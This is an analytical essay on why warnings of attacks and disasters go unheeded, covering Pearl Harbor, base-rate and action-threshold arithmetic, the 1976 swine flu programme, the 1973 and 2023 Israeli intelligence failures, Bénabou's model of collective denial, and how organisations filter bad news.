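Some historians think there was no adequate signal of the attack on Pearl Harbor for the Americans to find. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in 1991 that the failure was in collecting intelligence, because Japan never mentioned the raid in any message the Americans could read. They could read the diplomatic cipher but very little of the main naval code. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How the Japanese Did It* (2009) describes how Japan combined deception, radio intelligence, secure codes and strict secrecy to bring its carriers to Hawaii undetected. In *Pearl Harbor*, a study for the CIA, Northridge calls the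 fleet's presence "totally unsuspected" but also blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

Joseph Rochefort, who led the Navy's codebreakers in Hawaii, doubted that even the diplomatic messages would have helped there. Station HYPO (2018) quotes him as saying that he could only have warned Kimmel, who would have acted on instructions from Washington anyway. Kimmel insisted that he would have acted differently, but he had his reputation to defend.

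Missing information explains why nobody knew the time and place of the attack, but not why so few people treated Hawaii as a likely target. The idea was familiar, since the Secretary of the Navy had written in January 1941 that a war could easily begin with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blames planners' narrow expectations and describes "a routine obsession with a few dangers" that were familiar but not necessarily the most probable. Whether the commanders failed therefore depends on how probable an attack on Hawaii should have seemed, and on what precautions that probability justified.

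### How often a good warning is right

Even an accurate warning system gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. The base rate is how often the feared event happens in comparable cases, before anyone considers a specific warning. Suppose the base rate is 1 percent, the system detects 90 percent of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the occasions when no attack is coming. Over 10,000 occasions, the results would be:

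| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings, about 15 percent, are right. Someone who assumes each warning is false will be correct about 85 percent of the time. But the warnings are informative, because a warning raises the probability of an attack from 1 percent to about 15 percent, while silence lowers it to about 0.1 percent.

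Reducing false alarms increases the share of warnings that are right far more than detecting the last few attacks does. About 17 percent of the system's warnings would be right if it caught every attack, compared with 27 percent if it gave half as many false alarms.

A second report can help even more, provided it is independent. Each warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, because the chance of a warning is 90 percent when an attack is coming and 5 percent when it is not. One warning changes the odds from 1 to 99 into 18 to 99, and a second changes them to 324 to 99, or about 77 percent. If both reports come from the same diplomat, the second adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 15 percent, so a large number of warnings may be much weaker evidence than it appears. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, allows for such dependence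 in its model of an analyst who must decide whether to raise the alarm or wait.

### Acting on a warning that is probably false

A warning doesn't have to be probably true to deserve a response. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *e* the share of the loss that the precaution would avert. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Taking the precaution costs *C* for certain and leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

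*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which precaution costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. If *C* is 1, *L* is 100 and *e* is 0.5, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. A warning from the system above has a 15 percent probability of being correct, so a commander should act on every warning even though most are false. Responding to all 585 would cost 585 units and prevent an expected 50 units of loss in each of the 90 real cases, or 4,500 in total. Taking the same precaution on all 10,000 occasions, with or without a warning, would cost 10,000 units and prevent only 5,000.

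A commander who ignores a warning therefore needs a better defence than that most such warnings turn out to be wrong. The commander also has to show that the probability of the warning being right was below the threshold that justified the available precautions. Sometimes it is below that threshold. If the base rate were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, only about 1.8 percent of the system's warnings would be right, and ignoring them would be the slightly better policy.

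People often wait for much more certainty than this threshold requires. In a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling writes that one cause of surprise is that people cannot rise to the occasion until they are sure it has come, which is usually too late. Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that counting on a clear warning gives military planners a false sense of security. The threshold supports this argument when a precaution is a small burden compared with the loss it could prevent.

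The value of *e* depends on whether the precaution suits the danger. After the warnings of late November, General Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, prepared for sabotage. His men parked their aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, but this also made them easier to bomb, so the precaution had a negative *e* against an air raid.

Vague warnings make such mistakes more likely. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* defends politicians who ignored pandemic warnings before 2020, because they seldom included the likely severity or timing and offered few recommendations. The complaint is fair, since nobody can estimate *e* for an action that nobody has proposed. Some of the article's advice is worse, such as dropping words like "could" and "might" and adding as much detail as possible. Detail makes a danger easier to imagine, but a detailed scenario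 can't be more probable than the general danger it illustrates.

### Repeated, costly and irreversible precautions

The longer a precaution has to last, the more likely the threat must be to justify it. Suppose an alert costs 1 unit a day and would prevent a loss of 50 units if an attack came. A one-day alert is worthwhile if the chance of an attack that day is above 2 percent. But if a warning implies a 15 percent chance of an attack on an unknown day in the next ten, staying on alert throughout costs 10 units. The threshold is then 20 percent, so the alert is not worthwhile.

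Kimmel was in a similar position, because the attack came ten days after the war warning and nobody could tell him when the danger would pass. He had too few patrol planes to search the whole ocean around Hawaii every day, and constant flying would have worn out planes and crews he expected to need in the war. These are good reasons for not ordering full patrols, but they hardly justify leaving out easier measures, such as running the radar stations all day. The stations were supposed to operate for three hours each morning, and the operators who detected the attackers had stayed on after the scheduled end.

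Weather forecasters and emergency managers respond to uncertain warnings in stages. *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action* (Scolobig, Potter and colleagues, 2022) recommends cheap "no regrets" steps while confidence is low. These steps either reduce the need for later action or prepare for it. For example, an emergency manager can put drivers on standby when the chance of a flood is still too low to justify an evacuation.

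The case for waiting is stronger when a precaution cannot be undone, as long as waiting brings better information. If such a precaution costs 5 units and the first warning implies the usual 15 percent chance that the threat is real, acting at once has an expected net benefit of about 2.7 units. Waiting for a second independent report, and acting only if it confirms the first, raises this to 6.0 units if the delay does no harm. If the delay reduces the share of the loss averted from 50 to 20 percent, the expected net benefit of waiting falls to 1.9 units, so acting at once is better.

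Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* recounts how American health officials faced this choice in 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and asked Congress for $135 million. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If we assume, for illustration, that the vaccine could have averted half of such a loss, the action threshold was between about 4 and 7 percent. Many scientists at the time would have put the risk of a pandemic above that.

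One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others reportedly discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had some evidence for this: in 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the major outbreaks. The programme continued even after two later studies, one on six volunteers and one on monkeys, suggested that the virus was mild. The pandemic never came, and the programme had vaccinated 40 million people before officials suspended it over a rare neurological disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

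Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, even in hindsight. That seems right about making the vaccine, but the case for injecting it was weaker, because vaccine can be stored but an injection can't be undone. The programme also cost more than planned because lawsuits and compensation roughly doubled federal spending, which raises the threshold to between about 6 and 12 percent on the same assumption.

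The formula is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is a million units, a precaution costing 1 unit with an *e* of 0.5 has a threshold of 0.0002 percent. Almost any frightening story could meet that threshold, including one in which the precaution causes the catastrophe. The decision then depends on comparing the remote dangers of taking the precaution with those of not taking it, and estimates of such small probabilities are little better than guesses.

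### When people dispute the probability

Experts often disagree about *p* by a large factor. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 safety report that put the chance of a reactor accident like the later one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 in each year of a reactor's operation. For 100 reactors, that means anywhere from one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years. The estimates also left out human error.

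Disagreement among experts about the probability of a disaster matters only if their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acting. If one adviser says 5 percent and another says 60, a minister with a threshold of 2 percent can act without deciding who is right. If they say 0.5 and 20 percent and the minister trusts them equally, the average is about 10 percent, still well above the threshold. Waiting for them to agree would have the same effect as accepting the lower estimate.

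Even the base rate depends on which cases seem comparable. No foreign fleet had ever attacked Pearl Harbor, so a planner who looked at past attacks on Hawaii would have put the rate near zero. But Japan had begun its war with Russia in 1904 with a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, and a planner who looked at how Japan started wars would have been more worried. Both comparisons are defensible, so it is hard to prove that Kimmel's estimate was unreasonable, but he also could not treat a low base rate as an established fact.

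### Whether false alarms reduce later compliance

Acting on many false warnings does further harm if people stop responding to warnings. In January 2017 the British authorities issued their highest flood warnings for parts of England's east coast, and police tried to evacuate some communities. The flood never arrived. *Friday 13th and the Long-Term Cost of False Alarms* (Muir-Wood, 2017) reports that the water along the Lincolnshire coast stayed 1.2 metres below the level of the 2013 surge. People may stay at home the next time they are told to leave, but one false alarm can't show whether they will.

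Research has given mixed results on whether false alarms make later warnings less effective. In a 2009 study of tornadoes across the United States, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. This suggests that false alarms do harm, although the study measured casualties and not whether people took shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on decisions to evacuate, though they relied on residents' own accounts of their reasons.

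The two findings may be compatible. People can follow a hurricane on television for days, so they have less need to judge the warning by the record of past warnings, whereas a tornado may give them only minutes. Scolobig and colleagues list many other things that affect how people respond, including what they see outside, what their neighbours do, and whether they have transport and somewhere to go. Warning fatigue is probably real in some settings, but an official shouldn't assume it will be large.

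To include fatigue in the threshold, let *F* be the future loss that one false alarm causes by making people less responsive. The threshold becomes (*C* + *F*)/(*eL* + *F*). With the earlier figures and an *F* of 5 units, it rises from 2 percent to about 11 percent, so a warning with a 15 percent chance of being right still justifies action. *F* would have to be nearly eight times *C* before ignoring that warning became the better choice.

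### The European review of alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that governments regulate too many imaginary dangers. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) contained only cases where authorities had neglected a real danger. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. For the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not real.

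| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered too few of the hazards | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Fewer than 5 percent of the alleged false alarms met the definition. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

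The review shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it cannot show how often precautions prove unnecessary, because its 88 cases are not a sample of all precautions. Most came from a few books and articles that argue against excessive regulation. Hansen and Tickner also did not count neglected dangers by the same method, so these figures give little support to their claim that false alarms are far rarer than neglected dangers.

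The definition also keeps the number low by excluding any alarm that regulators did not act on. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, raised this objection in Cambridge Network's *Perils of precaution*. The article wrongly says that the review left the question of the MMR vaccine open, when the review reports that the large studies found no link with autism. But the objection is sound for anyone studying warnings, because the MMR scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense and led some parents to refuse a useful vaccine even though no government restricted it.

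A third of the cases are unresolved, and proving that something is harmless is much harder than finding some harm. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. A real risk may also be too small to justify regulation. They class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged sensitive forests at high altitude, although most American forests showed no known harm. That classification doesn't show whether a particular control was worth its cost, which depends on *C*, *e* and *L*.

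Successful precautions are also easy to mistake for false alarms. After the first volume, edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* named the Y2K computer bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, as a possible case for later study. Y2K is not among the 88. Programmers spent years repairing old software and few serious failures followed, as people would expect whether the repairs had worked or had been unnecessary. Comparing organisations that made the repairs with similar ones that did not would help to show which was true.

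## Beliefs that absorb contrary evidence

A commander can have good reason to dismiss each of ten warnings and still be wrong to dismiss all ten. This mistake is easy to make when the warnings arrive months apart, because the commander finds an innocent explanation for each one and is as confident as before when the next arrives.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous or they are confident of the theory. His evidence included an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colour for their suit, such as red spades. People needed longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes took them for normal ones at first. Once they had identified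 one odd card correctly, they recognised others much faster.

Jervis thought the habit could be rational. Nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a theory that has explained a great deal should survive a few observations that don't fit, since many of these turn out to be errors. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved. He crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other, and so failed to discover Neptune. Still, an astronomer who treats strange readings this way will usually be right. Governments have another reason to doubt contrary evidence, because another state may be trying to deceive them.

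Even so, Jervis thought that decision-makers more often keep a theory too long than give it up too soon. People who turn out to be right may be no more open-minded than those who turn out to be wrong. Winston Churchill judged Hitler correctly in the 1930s, but according to Jervis, he fitted each ambiguous report to his existing view, just as Neville Chamberlain did. Churchill's success supports his theory of Hitler but is weak evidence that he handled the reports well.

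Jervis also suggested that people can fit contradictory information into their existing beliefs more easily if it comes bit by bit than if it comes all at once. They can dismiss a small discrepancy, or make an exception for it, without changing the main belief. A large amount of contrary evidence at once makes the conflict much harder to overlook.

### Ten weak reports

Suppose an analyst initially puts the probability that a neighbouring state will attack at 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. Ten independent reports then arrive, each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't, so each report doubles the odds.

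| Reports considered together | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 10 | 95% |

An analyst who compares each report with the original 2 percent will get an estimate of about 4 percent ten times. If the threshold for action is 20 percent, this analyst will never recommend action, while one who keeps a running total will recommend it after the fourth report. The first analyst reads every report correctly but errs by starting again from 2 percent each time.

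The 95 percent figure holds only if the reports are independent. If all ten repeat one informant's story, the probability stays near 4 percent. Six reassuring reports that each halve the odds would cancel six of the alarming ones and lower the probability from 95 to 25 percent.

A single innocent explanation can also account for many reports at once. Suppose that, if no attack is coming, there is a one in ten chance that the neighbour is running a long programme of exercises that would produce all the same reports. The reports then cannot multiply the odds of an attack by more than ten, however many arrive, so the probability never rises above about 17 percent. To become more certain, the analyst would need a report that exercises would be unlikely to produce. But 17 percent is more than eight times the starting probability, and it may be well above the threshold for a minor precaution.

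### The assumption about Egypt in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli Military Intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep into Israel, especially at its air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The assumption was sensible because Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967. But President Sadat decided to fight a limited war without those weapons. His army needed only to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land that its anti-aircraft missiles could protect.

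The assumption had one apparent virtue, which was that analysts knew what evidence would overturn it. Jervis similarly advised decision-makers to work out before events what would count for and against their theories. But only the arrival of aircraft and missiles counted against this assumption, so more troops at the canal did not make analysts doubt it. An analyst who was sure that Egypt could not yet fight had to explain the troops some other way, and an exercise was a plausible explanation.

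Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar of the 1973 war, says in Ynet's *50 years and one day* that many people in Military Intelligence warned of the danger and that its chief, Eli Zeira, ignored them. By the last day before the war, Israel's leaders were urgently discussing whether it was imminent. After the war, Israel set up a unit to argue against prevailing assessments, and at the fiftieth anniversary senior officials were still saying that intelligence work had fundamentally changed.

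### The "Jericho Wall" plan

On 7 October 2023, one day after that anniversary, the Palestinian group Hamas broke through the border from Gaza, massacred civilians, overran military bases and took hostages. Israel had held a version of the attack plan for years under the code name "Jericho Wall".

The accounts differ on when the reports began. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* dates the first discovery of the plan to 2018, when officials also told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about it. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس* reports that intelligence on a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences arrived in 2016 and 2017. In May 2022 Military Intelligence obtained a more detailed version with clear operational elements.

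Most senior officers who discussed the plan took it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build, not as something it was about to do. Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* that the military dismissed such plans as unrealistic and unfeasible. Hamas was training to capture communities and bases, but this fitted either reading, since a group building up its forces also trains. According to testimony that Ynet describes, only two or three relatively junior non-commissioned officers in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, whom the army calls "V.", had warned of a large surprise assault.

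The army's scenarios made the Hamas plan look less likely. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for an attack without warning had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. In November 2022, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages gave one page to a large assault above ground, and called it a "raid", not an invasion. Jervis noted that British and French leaders in the 1930s knew that states with unlimited ambitions could exist but did not think Hitler's Germany was one of them. Israeli officers likewise knew what an invasion was, but put the Hamas plan in a category that called for fewer troops.

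JNS's *IDF probe* reports the findings of the army's investigation of the battle at one outpost, Paga. Between 60 and 80 attackers came in several waves, about as many as in the scenario for the whole border. The company at Paga had trained mainly for disturbances at the fence and lacked enough ammunition and equipment. Eighteen soldiers and commanders died.

Officers also saw only parts of the evidence. Some who read the plan in the year before the war did not know that the army had found the core of it in 2018. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said that he learned of it only in late October, after the war had begun. Sources told Ynet that commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years. That is a guess made in hindsight. But a plan that an enemy keeps improving for years is better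 evidence of intent than a single document, and officers needed both versions to see the improvement.

In the weeks before the attack, the army appointed red teams to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was being pragmatic and did not want escalation. Jervis had proposed devil's advocates, but he thought they would do better if they actually believed the unpopular view and had a stake in it, as V. and the few in the army who agreed with V. did.

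According to Bar-Joseph, the head of intelligence overruled many of his own people before the 1973 surprise, whereas most of the directorate shared the mistake before the one in 2023. The strategic conclusion was ignored both times, but in 1973 enough people supported it to start an argument at the top. A chief who listened to his staff could have learned of the danger in 1973, but in 2023 he would mostly have heard his own view repeated.

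### The Turgeman and Numa reviews

In November 2025 a committee led by retired major general Sami Turgeman reported on the quality of the army's inquiries into the attack. According to Israel National News, it reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. The committee judged some professional and thorough, others unclear about what had failed, and a few unsatisfactory. It thought all the commanders had tried to investigate honestly.

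The committee named six main causes:

- The army's perception of the threat from Hamas did not match reality.
- Intelligence officers understood the threat poorly and gave no adequate warning.
- The army did not deal with the "Jericho Wall" plan.
- Its organisational and operational culture was flawed.
- Its forces did not match the threats it had defined.
- Commanders made poor decisions during the night before the attack.

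The committee stressed that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. It found that units had gathered high-quality information which, if analysed professionally, could have led to an alert and a significant response. No one can safely claim as much about Pearl Harbor, because the Americans never read a message that mentioned the raid. But the Israeli information supported a stronger permanent defence more clearly than it supported an alert on a particular night. According to Ynet, Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice before, in the spring of 2022 and of 2023, and the Israeli agencies noticed neither occasion at the time. In April 2022 they did not yet have the detailed version of the plan.

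Turgeman's committee also found that the army had not properly investigated its handling of the plan. In December 2025 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave Roni Numa, another retired major general, and five other former senior officers two months to do so. Numa described his preliminary view in July 2026, saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," according to Israel National News. He also criticised units that had hoped to replace Arabic specialists with speech-to-text software. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports that his team, like Turgeman's, blames misinterpretation rather than missing information, and that the belief that Hamas was deterred lasted through the terms of three chiefs of staff.

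The team had still not published its findings in early October 2026, according to Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general quoted in Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה*. He suspects political motives, but he led one of the army's earlier inquiry teams and was about to release his own findings. On 4 October the army declared its investigations complete, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026), and Zamir gave V. a certificate for "intellectual courage".

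Neither review covered political leaders, and Turgeman's also left out the army's dealings with ministers and other security agencies. These omissions leave a serious gap in any account of why the belief lasted so long. Between 2021 and 2023, Israel's policy was to avoid targeting Hamas during fighting with a smaller group, Islamic Jihad. That policy made more sense if Hamas was deterred. Analysts may have convinced the government that Hamas was deterred, or the government's policy may have made analysts slower to doubt it. An inquiry limited to officers can't establish which happened.

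Zamir himself has called for a broader external investigation. Netanyahu's coalition has refused a state commission, saying that any inquiry should wait until the war ends and that a commission chosen by the head of the Supreme Court would be biased. Israel still had no state commission on the third anniversary of the attack. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that critics fear lost evidence and confused testimony. Fischhoff's work on hindsight suggests that the fear about testimony is reasonable.

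### Bénabou's model of collective denial

The analysts Jervis describes want the truth but misjudge it. People may also avoid a conclusion because it is painful, and do so more when others are avoiding it too. The economist Roland Bénabou modeled this collective denial in *Groupthink* (2013). Everyone in the model sees the same news, so nobody is following someone else who might know more, and nobody faces pressure to conform.

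Each member of a group decides whether to work on a joint project. The model runs in three stages:

1. Everyone sees whether the news about the project is good (H), with probability *q*, or bad (L). The project's value *θ* is *θH* after good news and *θL* after bad. Each person can accept bad news or deny it, which means remembering it as good. Denial may have a direct cost, *m*.
2. Each person chooses to work (*e* = 1), at a cost of *c*, or to stop (*e* = 0). Meanwhile they enjoy or dread the result they expect. The weight *s* measures how much this feeling matters to them.
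3. The results arrive, and person *i* receives *θ*[*αeᵢ* + (1 − *α*)*e₋ᵢ*], where *e₋ᵢ* is the average effort of everyone else.

The share 1 − *α* therefore measures how much each person's result depends on other people. A discount rate, *δ*, reduces the weight of later payoffs. Someone who denies bad news will carry on when accepting it would have made them stop.

Let *λ₋ᵢ* be the share of other people who accept the bad news, and let *r* be how strongly person *i* trusts a memory of good news. People who habitually deny bad news know this about themselves, so their *r* is lower. The net gain from denial is

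−*m* − *δ*[*c* − (*δ* + *s*)*αθL*] + *δsr*[(1 − *α*)*λ₋ᵢθL* + *θH* − *θL*].

Other people's attitudes enter only through the term (1 − *α*)*λ₋ᵢθL*. If *θL* is negative, meaning that carrying on after bad news does harm, the term is negative when others accept the news and zero when they deny it, so their denial makes denial more attractive. If *θL* is positive, the effect reverses.

For an example with invented numbers, let *θH* be 10, *θL* be −10, *q* be 0.9, *α* be 0.4, *c* be 1 and *s* be 0.4. To keep the sums simple, denial has no direct cost (*m* = 0) and there is no discounting (*δ* = 1). After bad news, the payoffs to one person are:

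| | Everyone else accepts the news | Everyone else denies it |
|---|---|---|
| This person accepts it | Result 0, feelings 0, total 0 | Result −6, feelings −2.4, total −8.4 |
| This person denies it | Result −5, feelings +4, total −1 | Result −11, feelings +3.2, total −7.8 |

When everyone else accepts the news and stops, the truth is easy to live with and denying it is not worthwhile. Someone who denies it gains 4 units of pleasant anticipation, but wastes 1 unit of effort and does 4 units of damage to their own result.

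When everyone else carries on, this person loses 6 and can't prevent it. Accepting the news means dreading that loss, which takes away another 2.4. Denying the news still makes results worse by 5, but it replaces the dread with hope worth 3.2. (The hope is a little weaker than before because a person in the habit of denial is only 90 percent sure that the news was good.) Feelings improve by 5.6, which is more than the 5 lost, so this person is better off denying the news.

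The same people with the same facts could therefore settle into either pattern, because no one gains by denying bad news when everyone else accepts it, or by accepting it when everyone else denies it. Each person ends up with 0 if they all accept the news and −7.8 if they all deny it. Someone working entirely alone (*α* = 1) would never deny the news with these numbers, since they would lose 11 units to gain 4.

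Both patterns are possible only if (1 − *q*)(*θH* − *θL*) is less than (1 − *α*)(−*θL*), which is the harm that other people's denial does to each person. In the example, the left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is 6. The weight on feelings must also be between about 0.36 and 0.5 in this example. Everyone faces the facts if the weight is below that range and denies them if it is above.

Denial limits itself when continuing to work helps other people. Suppose *θL* is 5, *c* is 3.5 and *s* is 0.2, with the other numbers unchanged. A person who works after bad news loses 1.5 on balance, though their colleagues benefit. If the colleagues have all stopped, denial brings at least 1.8 units of hope, which outweighs that loss. If they have all denied the news and are still working, the true outlook already includes 3 units from their efforts. Denial then improves this person's feelings by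 at most 1.4, so they would rather accept the facts. Denial can't take over the whole group, because each person who denies the news makes it easier for the others to face. Bénabou calls the useful kind of shared optimism "group morale" and gives team sports as an example.

In a hierarchy, denial spreads mostly from managers to workers. A worker may lose their job if managers ignore bad news, while managers lose little if a worker is too optimistic, so workers have more reason to join in their managers' denial than the reverse. The model also predicts more denial in close groups whose members can't easily leave, because more of each person's future depends on the others.

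Once people have committed themselves, bad news only spoils their hopes, so they have reason not to listen to anyone who brings it up. Yet they would have been better off agreeing in advance to protect dissenters. When *θL* is negative, denial always lowers average welfare across good and bad news. It does some of this harm in good times, because people who know they tend to deny bad news can't fully trust good news.

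### Evidence for denial and its rivals

The evidence for the psychological assumptions is fairly good. Bénabou cites two sets of experiments in which people learned how they ranked on intelligence tests and, in one set, on physical attractiveness. People adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, which suggests that it came from caring about the result rather than from poor arithmetic.

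There is much less evidence that denial spreads from person to person. Bénabou wrote that no one had yet formally studied such motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries. Cheng and colleagues studied the American housing bubble and found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than real-estate lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never moved the money out, although they could have at nearly any point.

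These facts count against two of the rival explanations. People who only pretended to agree with their bosses would have protected their own savings, and cynical traders who expected a crash would not have bought houses. But the facts do not separate denial from honest error, because someone who sincerely misjudged the housing market would also have bought a house. Working in the business may have made the managers overconfident. A better test would compare groups that have the same information and differ only in whether one member's optimism harms the others. The model predicts that denial will spread where optimism harms others and limit itself where it does not, whereas honest error gives no reason to expect a difference.

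Jervis was sceptical of wishful thinking as an explanation. He thought many apparent cases came from people's expectations rather than their desires, and that expectations usually had more influence when the two conflicted. In the 1960s American officials wanted to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, yet they interpreted ambiguous evidence as showing that it was not. He also thought people were especially alert to a grave danger if they believed they could protect themselves against it. If so, people should be least likely to deny a danger when they have a remedy.

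The two theories are hard to separate in the Israeli case. Bénabou's account fits an officer near Gaza who thought the plan was real but whose superiors refused to send more troops, since that officer faced a frightening truth and had little power to change it. But the published findings contain no direct evidence of such motives, and simpler causes explain a good deal. Officers who never learned of the 2018 version could not have been in denial about it. Those who did know could sincerely think the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities, especially since the army had focused most of its intelligence effort on Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets.

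Deception also played a part. Hamas used mass protests at the border fence as cover for planting explosives, which gave reports of activity there an innocent explanation. Deception works best on people who already hold a belief it can support, so it tends to add to honest error rather than replace it. Deception also can't explain why the army discounted a document that Hamas had not meant it to see.

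Each explanation calls for a different remedy. When scattered reports lead to honest error, someone should be able to correct it by putting them all in one file and keeping a running total. Analysts facing deception need evidence that the enemy would find hard to fake. Neither remedy would help much against denial, because people who find the conclusion unbearable will also find reasons to doubt the evidence. It would be more useful to make the truth easier for them to accept, for example by having extra troops ready to send.

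## Warnings that stop inside an organisation

The few Israeli soldiers who believed that Hamas could carry out its plan were too junior to move troops, and some of their superiors did not know how long the army had possessed the plan. Many large organisations have the same problem. Someone several levels down knows the relevant fact, or has even reached the right conclusion, but the people who could act on it never hear it, hear a milder version, or ask for proof that nobody can supply.

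### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way division of labour and hierarchy cause safety information to be lost without anyone meaning to hide it. One example began in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that had designed the reactor, realised that the same mistake at full power could leave the fuel uncovered. In February 1978 he wrote a memo asking the company to send operators new instructions. Another department had questions about the wording, and nobody settled them. The instructions had still not gone out on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island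 in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

Nobody suppressed Dunn's memo, but it became one of many unfinished tasks in a department that did not know how much depended on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger similarly, as a failure to put together risks that separate teams already knew about.

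Some filtering is unavoidable. If 1,000 engineers each sent their director one concern a month, and the director spent five minutes on each, reading them would take 83 hours a month, about half the director's working time. Somebody lower down has to decide which concerns go up, and that person usually sees only one part of the system. Estimates can also change greatly on the way up. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000.

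### Reluctance to carry bad news upward

People also filter what they say about dangers they understand well. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported in 1970 that people pass on good news more readily than bad, even when they had no part in causing it. At work, they also fear the consequences of speaking up. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85 percent recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important problem with a superior. The fear they mentioned most was being seen as negative or as troublemakers. The sample is small and the answers rely on memory, but the finding suggests that silence is ordinary and does not require an unusually harsh boss.

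An organisation where people report few problems can look safer than it is. When Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in hospitals in the 1990s, units with more open, better-led nursing teams had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report mistakes.

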